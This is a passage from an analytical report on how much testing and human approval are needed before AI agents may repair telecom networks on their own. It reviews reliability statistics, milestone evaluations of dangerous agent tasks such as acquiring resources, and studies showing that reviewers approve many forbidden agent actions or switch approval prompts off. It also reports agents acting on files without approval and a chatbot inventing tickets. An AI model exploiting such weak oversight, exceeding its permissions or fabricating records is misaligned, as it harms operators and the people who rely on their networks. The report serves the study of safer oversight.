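If the trials are independent, an agent that gets each one right with probability p gets n in a row right with probability pⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that an agent is more reliable than p, n has to be so large that an agent with a reliability of exactly p would pass every trial no more than 5 percent of the time:

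pⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

With p = 0.95 the answer is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 trials without a failure.

| Reliability to show | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Time to reach 95% confidence at 200 faults a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 59 | 90 | 3.5 months |
| 99% | 299 | 459 | 1.5 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 15 years |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 150 years |
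| 99.999% | 299,572 | 460,515 | 1,500 years |

Dividing 3 by the maximum acceptable error rate gives roughly the number of trials a system must complete without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it meets that limit. An annex to the safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic. In the table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, software needs 3,000 demands without a failure for safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and 300,000 for SIL 4, the highest level. For functions in frequent use, the annex counts hours instead, and even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a failure.

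Researchers often run far fewer trials. If an agent succeeds on all 20 tasks in a test, solving p²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.861, so the result supports a reliability of only about 86 percent. Incident-Arena, the repair test with the strictest definition of success, has 20 tasks, so a perfect score on it wouldn't show that an agent is 95 percent reliable.

### Allowing for a few failures

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that is 99 percent reliable has only a 55 percent chance of passing 59 trials in a row. An operator can instead run a longer test and allow a few failures.

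| Failures permitted | Trials to show 95% reliability | Trials to show 99.9% reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 153 | about 7,800 |
| 5 | 208 | about 10,500 |

If a test has 208 trials and allows up to five failures, the agent that is 99 percent reliable passes 98 percent of the time, while one that is 95 percent reliable passes no more than 5 percent of the time. Five failures in 208 is a score of 97.6 percent, so an agent has to score well above a threshold to show that its reliability meets it. The earlier example of 190 right decisions out of 200, a score of 95 percent, supports a reliability of just under 92 percent.

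The operator has to set these numbers before testing begins. If the operator restarts the count after every failure, an agent that is only 95 percent reliable will eventually get 59 trials in a row right, after about 390 trials on average. Restarting seems fair when engineers have repaired the cause of the failure, but the repair may not have worked. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious rule from the 1990s, which counts the failure along with the earlier successes and assumes that the repair changed nothing. In the paper's example, one failure raises the number of trials required from 4,602 to 9,229.

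*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the zero-failure calculation to language models. The models translate written requirements into a formal engineering language, and a program checks each draft against the language's rules and returns it for revision until it conforms. Of 604 cases, 309 conformed at the first attempt and all 604 did after revision, which supports a success rate of at least 99.5 percent. This bound applies only to similar requirements with the same four models and the same checker. A translation that conforms can still misstate what the engineer wanted.

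### Butler and Finelli's million years

The most critical systems would need too many trials to test in practice. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed.

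| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too little evidence to distinguish this computer reliably from one that fails ten times as often. In one example, the engineers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years even if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

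Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they are found, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line to predict when the program will reach the threshold. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed, according to this projection, would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But nobody can verify by testing that the failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would probably show no joint failures, even though they would be about a thousand times as frequent as independence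 implies.

Experiments on less reliable programs give good reason to doubt that failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Butler and Finelli's calculations include an exception. Test time depends on how many inputs a system receives, so a system that handles one input a day, and that engineers can test at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing. They set this case aside because such a system isn't real-time. But a network agent that handles 200 faults a year is much closer to this case than to the flight computer.

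A trial of an agent takes far longer than a tenth of a second. Incident-Arena's limit is an hour. If each trial takes that long, 2,995 trials would occupy one test system for 125 days, or 100 test systems for just over a day. Showing 99.999 percent reliability would take the 100 systems about four months, which is expensive but possible. Showing that an agent that takes 1,000 actions a year causes no more than one catastrophe in a billion hours would take about 342 million trials, or 390 years on the same 100 systems. Butler and Finelli's argument therefore still applies to ruling out national outages by testing alone, but not to most thresholds for ordinary repairs.

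### How little a clean record justifies

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics to work out what an engineer should believe about the failure rate after a test, starting with a prior belief and updating it with the results.

An engineer who has no useful prior belief about a system's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. If every error rate for an agent's actions seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n correct actions in a row, the chance that the next m are all correct is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After 1,000 correct actions, the agent has about a 50 percent chance of getting the next 1,000 right. For a 95 percent chance, the operator would need to have seen about 19,000 correct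 actions in a row.

A stronger starting belief in the system's reliability reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who wants a 50 percent chance that a system will run for a million hours, and who tests it for 1,000 hours. In one version of the calculation, the engineer must have put the chance at 46 percent before the test began, so the test added four percentage points.

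They found other kinds of evidence almost as weak. If a development method has produced a good system in each of n projects, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so ten successes out of ten justify expecting only a 92 percent chance. Even that figure depends on the new project resembling the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

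Daniels and Tudor think this is too gloomy. Some 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and in nearly 30 years nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed to the aviation standard and failed to meet its requirements. That is a strong record for the standard, but it became available only after the aircraft had flown. No comparable record exists for language model agents, and the standard's methods depend on checking code against precise requirements, which can't be done with a model's weights.

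### Ways to claim more

Several methods let an operator make a stronger claim about reliability than testing alone would support. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation then uses the least favourable starting belief consistent with them.

Conservative starting beliefs about software's reliability require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad wanted a 99 percent probability that software would handle its next 46 demands. With an ordinary starting belief, this took 4,602 demands without a failure, and with conservative ones it took between 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, the conservative totals rose to between 52,000 and 63,000. For some starting beliefs, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

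The method helps most when an engineer has good reason to think the software might have no faults at all, because a long record without failures then makes this more likely. That might be a reasonable starting assumption for a few lines of code that block a forbidden command, but not for a language model, which people expect to make mistakes.

Testing components separately can reduce the number of trials far more. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous change at most once in 100 actions, and a separate check misses at most one dangerous change in 50. If the two fail independently, a dangerous change gets through at most once in 5,000 actions. The operator could show this with about 300 trials of the agent and 150 of the check, all without a failure, instead of about 15,000 of the whole system. But this reduction depends entirely on the two failing independently, an assumption that Butler and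 Finelli said nobody could test.

Littlewood proposed a way round this. A complex main system has a simple backup, and engineers try to prove mathematically that the backup is free of faults. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 percent chance that the proof or the backup is flawed, the two together fail about once in a million. This also assumes independence, in this case between a failure of the main system and a flaw in the backup's design. That is more plausible than assuming that two programs tend to fail on different inputs. An operator could aim for such a proof with a rule like "never restart both routers of a pair at once", but not with "always find the right cause", because nobody can write that down precisely enough to prove.

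The remaining option is to claim a lower reliability. The protection software for the Sizewell B reactor was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only a claim of one failure in 1,000, and a review of the whole plant's safety found that this was enough. The limit on what anyone can claim for software depends on the system and the available evidence, and it changes as computers become faster and simulated tests cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000.

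### Clean sheets and checkpoints

Serious accidents usually require several things to go wrong in sequence, so a tester may never see a complete one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what tests of the separate steps can show about dangerous tasks that an AI agent might complete, such as acquiring resources for itself. Evaluators divide a task into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and run it several times. A "clean sheet" means the agent failed every run, which is a good result because the task is dangerous.

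Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails ten runs at each. Forty failed runs of the whole task would show, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent succeeds less than 8.8 percent of the time. Forty failures spread over the milestones put a much lower limit on its success rate. In the worst case consistent with them, the agent passes each milestone 8.8 percent of the time, so it completes all four in a row about once in 16,600 tries (0.088⁴).

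In deployment the agent may try again and again, and its chance of eventual success depends on what a failure erases. Under full reset, each failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, it keeps every milestone it has passed. If the agent passes each of k milestones with a small probability p and makes B attempts, its chance of finishing is roughly Bpᵏ under full reset and (Bp)ᵏ ÷ k! under full retention. The same 40 failures therefore keep the risk below 1 percent for at least 169 attempts under full reset, but for only 10 under full retention. (An attempt here is one try at one milestone.)

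The main result is a formula for the number of clean runs. For a chance of completion no greater than ε, with confidence 1 − α, the number is approximately

ln(1/α) × (Bᵃ ÷ (a! × ε))^(1/K)

Checkpoints divide the task into segments, and a failure erases progress only within the current segment. In the formula, a is the number of segments that the agent is still unlikely to finish within B attempts, and K is the number of milestones in those segments. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts raises the number of test runs required by 19 percent under full reset, by 41 percent with one checkpoint in the middle, and by 100 percent under full retention. For a million attempts and a risk of 1 in 10,000, evaluators need about 1,200 runs under full reset and 16 million under full retention. They should divide the runs equally among the milestones in the unfinished segments. The formula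 is exact only in the limit of very rare events, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give bounds that hold for any number of attempts.

An operator could apply the same reasoning to a chain of safeguards. A bad change takes down the network only if the agent proposes it, an automatic check misses it, a trial site shows no symptoms, and the rollback fails. If engineers restore everything after each near miss, all of these steps must happen again to cause an outage. But if an earlier mistake stays in place, such as an alarm that the agent switched off, fewer further failures can cause one, and the operator needs far more testing.

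All of this depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that at every point in deployment, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the test. The tests don't show whether this holds. The assumption fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts, or if the prepared starting points differ from the situations the agent reaches on its own. It also fails if one hidden cause, such as a false alarm, misleads the agent, the check and the trial site's monitoring at once. The model Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use also excludes other routes to the same outcome. They cite an earlier study which found that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

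### Whether the assumptions hold for language models

The figure of 59 trials assumes that the trials resemble real use, are independent and are graded correctly, and that the system doesn't change. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for a language model agent.

Repeating a task is not the same as trying a new one. If an agent passes 20 tasks 15 times each, the operator has 300 successes, but an agent that always behaves the same way on the same task has really passed only 20 trials. The result then supports 86 percent instead of 99 percent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

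(variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ N) ÷ M

Repeating runs on the same faults reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from testing only a sample of faults. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 90 percent of faults and succeeds half the time on the rest, for an average of 95 percent. Three runs on each of 20 faults give a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, and even unlimited runs on those 20 would leave it at 3.4. Spreading the same 60 runs over 60 different faults lowers it to 2.8. Repeated runs also can't correct for test tasks that don't resemble the agent's real work.

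Real agents tend to get the same outcome when run twice on the same task. *LEAF* (2026), a test of language models that control robots, ran fresh agents twice on tasks that had already gone wrong. The two runs had the same outcome in 90 percent of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and in 72 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of this agreement is chance, since two agents that usually succeed will often both succeed.

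Even different faults may not be independent, because one storm or one faulty update can cause hundreds of them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure makes another failure more likely on the next trial. An agent with a 5 percent error rate passes 59 independent trials 5 percent of the time. If half of its failures are followed directly by another, it passes 20 percent of the time, and if nine in ten are, it passes 70 percent of the time. To bring that chance back down to 5 percent, the operator would need 112 clean trials in the first case and 559 in the second. In the extreme case, every trial has the same result as the first, so the whole test gives no more evidence than a single trial. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability estimates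 extremely optimistic.

Many short tests also can't replace a long one. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. An engineer who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen it run perfectly for almost four years, then fail on 29 February 2020. A thousand agents watching a thousand sites for one day would produce plenty of data, but none about yearly events such as holiday traffic or an expiring certificate.

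Grading errors matter most when the threshold is high. If a grader misses half of an agent's mistakes, an agent with a 5 percent error rate passes the 59-trial test 22 percent of the time. If the grader wrongly fails one good repair in 1,000, a perfect agent passes the 2,995-trial test only 5 percent of the time. The language model that grades diagnoses in SREGym agreed with an expert on 95 percent of a sample, which is accurate enough to rank agents but not nearly enough to certify 99.9 percent reliability. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made large numbers of tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment and the grading mattered more.

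### What survives a change

Daniels and Tudor state the traditional rule for software, which is that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and in the same conditions of use. After any change, testing must start again unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter. Engineers can sometimes show this for ordinary software by tracing which parts of the program a change affects, but they can't do so for a new language model, because all of its behaviour may have changed. Newer models are usually better on average, but not on every task.

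An operator that gathers evidence only from 200 live faults a year would have to run the same model for 15 years to show 99.9 percent reliability. The provider will probably retire the model long before then. Changes to the instructions, the tools or the monitoring data also require retesting, though engineers may be able to limit it to the faults those changes affect.

The old model's scores don't apply to the new model, but engineers can reuse the test cases, the grading software and any evidence about parts that haven't changed, such as a rollback mechanism. They can run both versions on the same cases and examine each case that only the old version passed. If the new version does worse on 1 percent of faults, 299 cases give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those faults. Showing which of two alternatives is better takes much more testing when their success rates are close.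 *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, estimates that certifying the best of several recovery actions would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action when their success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The old version's record can also serve as a starting belief about the new version's reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian work on systems that replace older ones or move to a new environment. That approach requires some reason to think the new system is at least as good, which for a language model would have to come from testing it.

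A change in the network can invalidate test results even if the agent stays the same. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its engineers reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, which had a different flight path. If a phone network adds routers from a new manufacturer, the agent's earlier results on routing faults might no longer hold, though those on failed fans and power supplies probably would. An operator that records results by type of fault and equipment will therefore have fewer tests to repeat.

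### Simulation, replay and shadow running

An operator can test an agent in three ways without letting it touch the live network. In simulation, engineers break a copy of the system and let the agent repair it. In replay, the agent receives the recorded data from a past incident and proposes a response. In shadow running, it receives live alarms and chooses an action, but the action doesn't take effect, and engineers handle the fault as usual.

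| | Simulation | Replay | Shadow running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the faults | Engineers' choice | Past incidents | Whatever happens now |
| Number of trials | As many as the operator can pay for | Limited by the archive | Limited by the live fault rate |
| Effects of the agent's actions | Visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| False alarms and healthy equipment | Only if engineers include them | Only if the archive includes them | Included |
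| After a model update | Run again at once | Run again at once | Start again |

Simulation is the only one of the three that shows whether a repair works and lasts. It is also the only practical way to run thousands of trials, or to test faults too dangerous to wait for. But engineers can simulate only the faults they think of, on a copy that is usually smaller and tidier than the real network. A copy of one core site, for example, wouldn't have reproduced the congestion that spread between KDDI's exchanges.

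Replaying past incidents tests an agent on real faults, but the recording stops being useful when the agent departs from what the engineers did. If the agent requests a log that nobody saved, the test cannot supply it, and if it proposes a different remedy, nobody knows whether that remedy would have worked. The model's training data may also have included a published account of the incident. Engineers who tune the agent on some incidents cannot use the same ones as evidence that it is reliable, so they need to keep others in reserve.

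Shadow running comes closest to real conditions, because faults occur in their natural mix on the current network. It still tests only the agent's first decision on each fault, because once an engineer acts, the agent sees the result of the engineer's action and not of its own. The engineers also shouldn't see the agent's proposals before they decide, or the two will look more alike than they are. A disagreement isn't necessarily the agent's mistake, so someone has to judge each one after the fault is over.

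How long shadow running takes depends on how often faults occur. With 200 faults a year, an operator could show 95 percent reliability in a few months but could not realistically show 99.9 percent. Engineers in Hangzhou close 8,000 radio tickets a month, so a shadow agent there would handle the 2,995 faults needed to show 99.9 percent in about 11 days. If one storm caused half of those faults, though, they would count as far fewer than 2,995 independent trials, and the operator would do better to spread the same number over a year.

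## What does human approval add?

An operator whose agent hasn't met its reliability threshold can still use it if an engineer approves each change. How much safer that makes the network depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the engineer catches. If the agent is wrong with probability e, and the engineer rejects a share d of its wrong proposals, the error rate after review is

e × (1 − d)

If an agent is wrong 5 percent of the time and an engineer catches 90 percent of its errors, a wrong change takes effect in 0.5 percent of cases. If the engineer approves everything, the rate stays at 5 percent, even though the records will show that a person approved every change.

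Engineers also refuse some good proposals, and review takes time. Let r be the share of right proposals that the engineer refuses, and D the average cost of waiting for a decision. B is again the benefit of a right action and C the cost of a wrong one. Approval is better than letting the agent act alone when

e × d × C > (1 − e) × r × B + D

The left side is the harm that review prevents. The right side is the benefit lost through refusals, plus the delay. This assumes that a fault goes unrepaired when the engineer refuses a proposal, which overstates the loss if the engineer then fixes the fault by hand.

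### Eighty reviewers and 960 decisions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both d and r. In the study, 80 volunteers were each asked to approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an office agent. Half of the actions broke a rule that the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that an earlier step filled it with raw invoice data.

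Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Good actions refused | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's rules and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

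Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. With the short description, reviewers like these would let through about 28 wrong actions and refuse 79 good ones. With the last interface, they would let through 12 and refuse 135. Even if the delay does no harm, approval with either interface is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. The ratio is easily that high for a change to a core router, but probably not for restarting a base station that has already failed.

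Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging the same facts reduced wrong approvals by another 8 points, but with so few participants that could be chance. Rearranging didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 out of 30 of those with each of the two fuller interfaces.

These reviewers had nothing at stake, and an engineer responsible for the network would probably be more careful. But half of the proposals they saw were bad, and an engineer who sees one bad proposal in 20 has less reason to stay alert. The extra 17 seconds understates the delay in operations, where most of the wait is for an engineer to become available.

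### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of its requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 percent of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent.

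To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors lowers an agent's error rate only from 5 percent to 4.3 percent.

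Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that it sells as part of the product and that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own code at risk. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) provides supporting evidence from an exploratory analysis, in which people who decided on actions one at a time approved 40 percent of those that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do.

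Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent acted without asking for approval, sometimes because the user had turned off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine whatever the program contains.

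*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. An operator therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that its agent is ready to act alone. Google says it instead gives an agent more autonomy based on answers that experts have verified.

Companies required approval for software changes before language models existed. sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on system design, cites a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million software and system changes. Approval boards at financial firms accepted over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a Google team that studies software delivery, reports no evidence that formal external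 approval is associated with fewer failed changes, and finds that it slows delivery. But this is a correlation, and companies with riskier systems may choose stricter approval, which would hide some of its benefit.

People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety concerns. But an operator could reasonably ask its engineers to approve one repair plan, with its expected effects and a way to reverse it, instead of 20 separate commands.

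### Automation bias

Reviewers who read every proposal can still defer to the agent. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to. An engineer might approve a needless rollback, for example, or overlook a fault that the agent never mentioned. An approval step can't prevent the second error, because there is no proposal to refuse.

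Some of the clearest measurements of how people review AI suggestions come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

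The effect was smaller among the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. In another 29, they corrected a mistake after seeing correct advice. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so when the advice was wrong, the experts gave way to it more than 7 percent of the time. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

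Asking engineers to write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's might make their approval more reliable, though it would lose much of the time the agent saves. Having the agent explain itself takes less time but is less dependable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An approval screen with a single button for "yes" and a long form for "no" would have the same problem.

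*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine are weak evidence about experts, because they tested paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker effects or none. The mammogram experiment shows that experts can show the bias too, but it used a simulated system whose suggestions were wrong unusually often. None of these studies tested network engineers, so an operator can't take its value of d from them.

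### Why a good agent is hard to supervise

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the underlying problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

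An engineer who approves proposals has an easier job than someone watching a dial, since each request demands a response. But rare errors are still hard to catch. At 95 percent accuracy, one proposal in 20 is wrong, so the engineer is regularly reminded that the agent makes mistakes. At 99.9 percent, an engineer who reviews 200 proposals a year sees one wrong proposal every five years. Improving the agent can therefore make the reviewer worse. If the agent's error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent while the share of errors that the engineer catches falls from 90 to 50 percent, the share of all proposals that are wrong but still get approved stays at 0.5 percent.

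Supervisors also lose their skills over time. Bainbridge noted that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may now be an inexperienced one. People develop operating knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, and it becomes harder to recall when they rarely use it. The first generation of supervisors relies on skills learned under manual control, which later generations won't have.

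Engineers who take over also need to know the current state of the system. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken by an alarm at 3 a.m. has no such preparation, and approving the agent's proposal may then be the quickest way to appear decisive.

Bainbridge suggested letting people control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or at least practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the practice should teach general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

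Google takes nearly the opposite view. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work, and want engineers to design safeguards and test data instead. That seems sensible for routine restarts, but Google's AI Operator hands engineers the cases it can't diagnose, and they need manual skills most for those cases.

An operator can measure d directly by planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them from taking effect. By the calculation for failure-free trials, engineers would have to reject 29 planted errors in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they catch more than 90 percent. The planted errors need to resemble the agent's real ones, because obvious mistakes would inflate the result. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert,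 because people would stop trusting it. A few planted errors a month would probably avoid that, but the test would take a long time.

### What assistance achieves by itself

A model can be useful without proposing changes for approval. Google reports that suggesting a likely cause cut time to mitigate by 10 percent, and that its investigation dashboards, which gather the relevant data for each incident and flag anomalies, cut it by roughly 44 percent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe a controlled comparison for the larger figure, which covers only the incidents that the dashboards support. Those incidents may be easier to speed up than others, so the 10 percent figure is the safer guide to what assistance achieves in general.

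The best field evidence from a network comes from an exhibition in Tokyo in June 2025. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) describes how 105 engineers were given a chatbot while they built and ran the exhibition's network of about 700 devices from several manufacturers. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could search design documents, read job tickets and run commands on routers and switches. To avoid disrupting the network, the researchers disabled its ability to change configurations.

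The engineers rated 389 of the chatbot's 4,007 responses, and 68.1 percent of the ratings were positive. The chatbot was rated best at checking device status (77.0 percent positive) and worse at troubleshooting (58.7 percent). Specialists from the equipment manufacturers, who had received less instruction in using it, gave positive ratings to 43.8 percent of the responses they rated, but they rated only 32.

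These ratings measure whether engineers found a response helpful, not whether it was correct. The engineers chose which responses to rate, and rated only one in ten. Nakamura and Eguchi didn't measure whether the chatbot made repairs faster. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the leading models, so a current model would probably do better.

Of the 1,427 commands the chatbot ran, 14.9 percent failed because of incorrect syntax. When one engineer asked for the tickets assigned to a certain organisation, the chatbot invented every ticket it listed. Such mistakes mostly just wasted the engineers' time, because the chatbot couldn't change the network's configuration.

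### Right nine times out of ten

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This is because a wrong suggestion usually does much less harm than a wrong action.

Suppose an agent diagnoses 100 faults and gets 90 right. As an assistant, it saves an engineer 10 minutes with each right suggestion and wastes 5 with each wrong one, for a net saving of 850 minutes. It would break even at 33 percent accuracy. Now suppose the agent acts alone, and each right action saves 20 minutes of outage while each wrong one adds 380. It saves 1,800 minutes and adds 3,800, for a net increase of 2,000 minutes of outage.

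Assistance saves time only if the engineer catches enough of the wrong suggestions. If following one adds 380 minutes of outage, and a minute of outage counts the same as a minute of work, the 850 minutes saved are lost once the engineer follows about 23 percent of the wrong suggestions. People using the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved a similar share of forbidden actions, 24 percent. A minute of outage on a phone network matters far more than a minute of an engineer's time, so in practice the engineer would have to follow an even smaller share for assistance to be worthwhile.

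### As good as a human operator

If approval adds less safety than it seems to, an operator might instead require the agent to be as reliable as the engineer it replaces. The operator would then need to know how often engineers make mistakes, but few measurements have been published. The nearest common measure is the change fail rate, which DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback or an urgent fix. DevX's *The DORA Metrics in 2026* puts the benchmark for elite teams below 5 percent. DevX is a trade publication and a weak source for this figure, but the figure suggests that even very good teams reverse or repair some of their changes.

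In DBA-Bench, human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the scenarios. These numbers don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that an agent with 95 percent accuracy is about as good as a person. The change fail rate covers planned software releases that have already passed tests and review, and it counts a small glitch the same as a large outage. I found no comparable rate for engineers on phone networks or power grids.

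The argument for holding an agent to a human standard is that people would otherwise do the work, and they also make mistakes, as KDDI's maintenance crew did. An operator that demands near perfection from an agent but tolerates a higher error rate from its staff may have more outages than necessary.

But an agent with the same error rate as a person can cause more harm, because it can act much more often. If engineers make 200 changes a year and 5 percent fail, that is 10 failures. An agent that makes 2,000 changes has to be 99.5 percent accurate to cause no more than 10. The agent could be less accurate than this if its additional changes fix faults that would otherwise have waited for days, since those benefits offset some of the harm. It would need to be more accurate if each of its mistakes does more damage than a person's would, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's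 failures can reach further and spread faster.

The agent should also be compared with an engineer who has the model's help, because the operator could choose supervised assistance instead. In the earlier example, the agent needed 97 percent accuracy to match an engineer who was right 99 percent of the time but took 8 minutes longer. If assistance cut that delay by 44 percent, the agent would need about 97.9 percent, and more if assistance also prevented some of the engineer's mistakes.

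A human standard also becomes easier to meet as people lose practice. If an operator compares its agent with engineers who haven't repaired a routing fault by hand for five years, the agent may do better partly because automation has made the engineers worse. To keep the standard from falling, the operator should test its engineers on a fixed set of faults before the agent takes over and use their result as the agent's minimum. Even that minimum is too low for changes that could take down a whole region, because KDDI's engineers were presumably competent by ordinary standards and the company still had a major outage.

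## Can outside checks and handovers lower the threshold?

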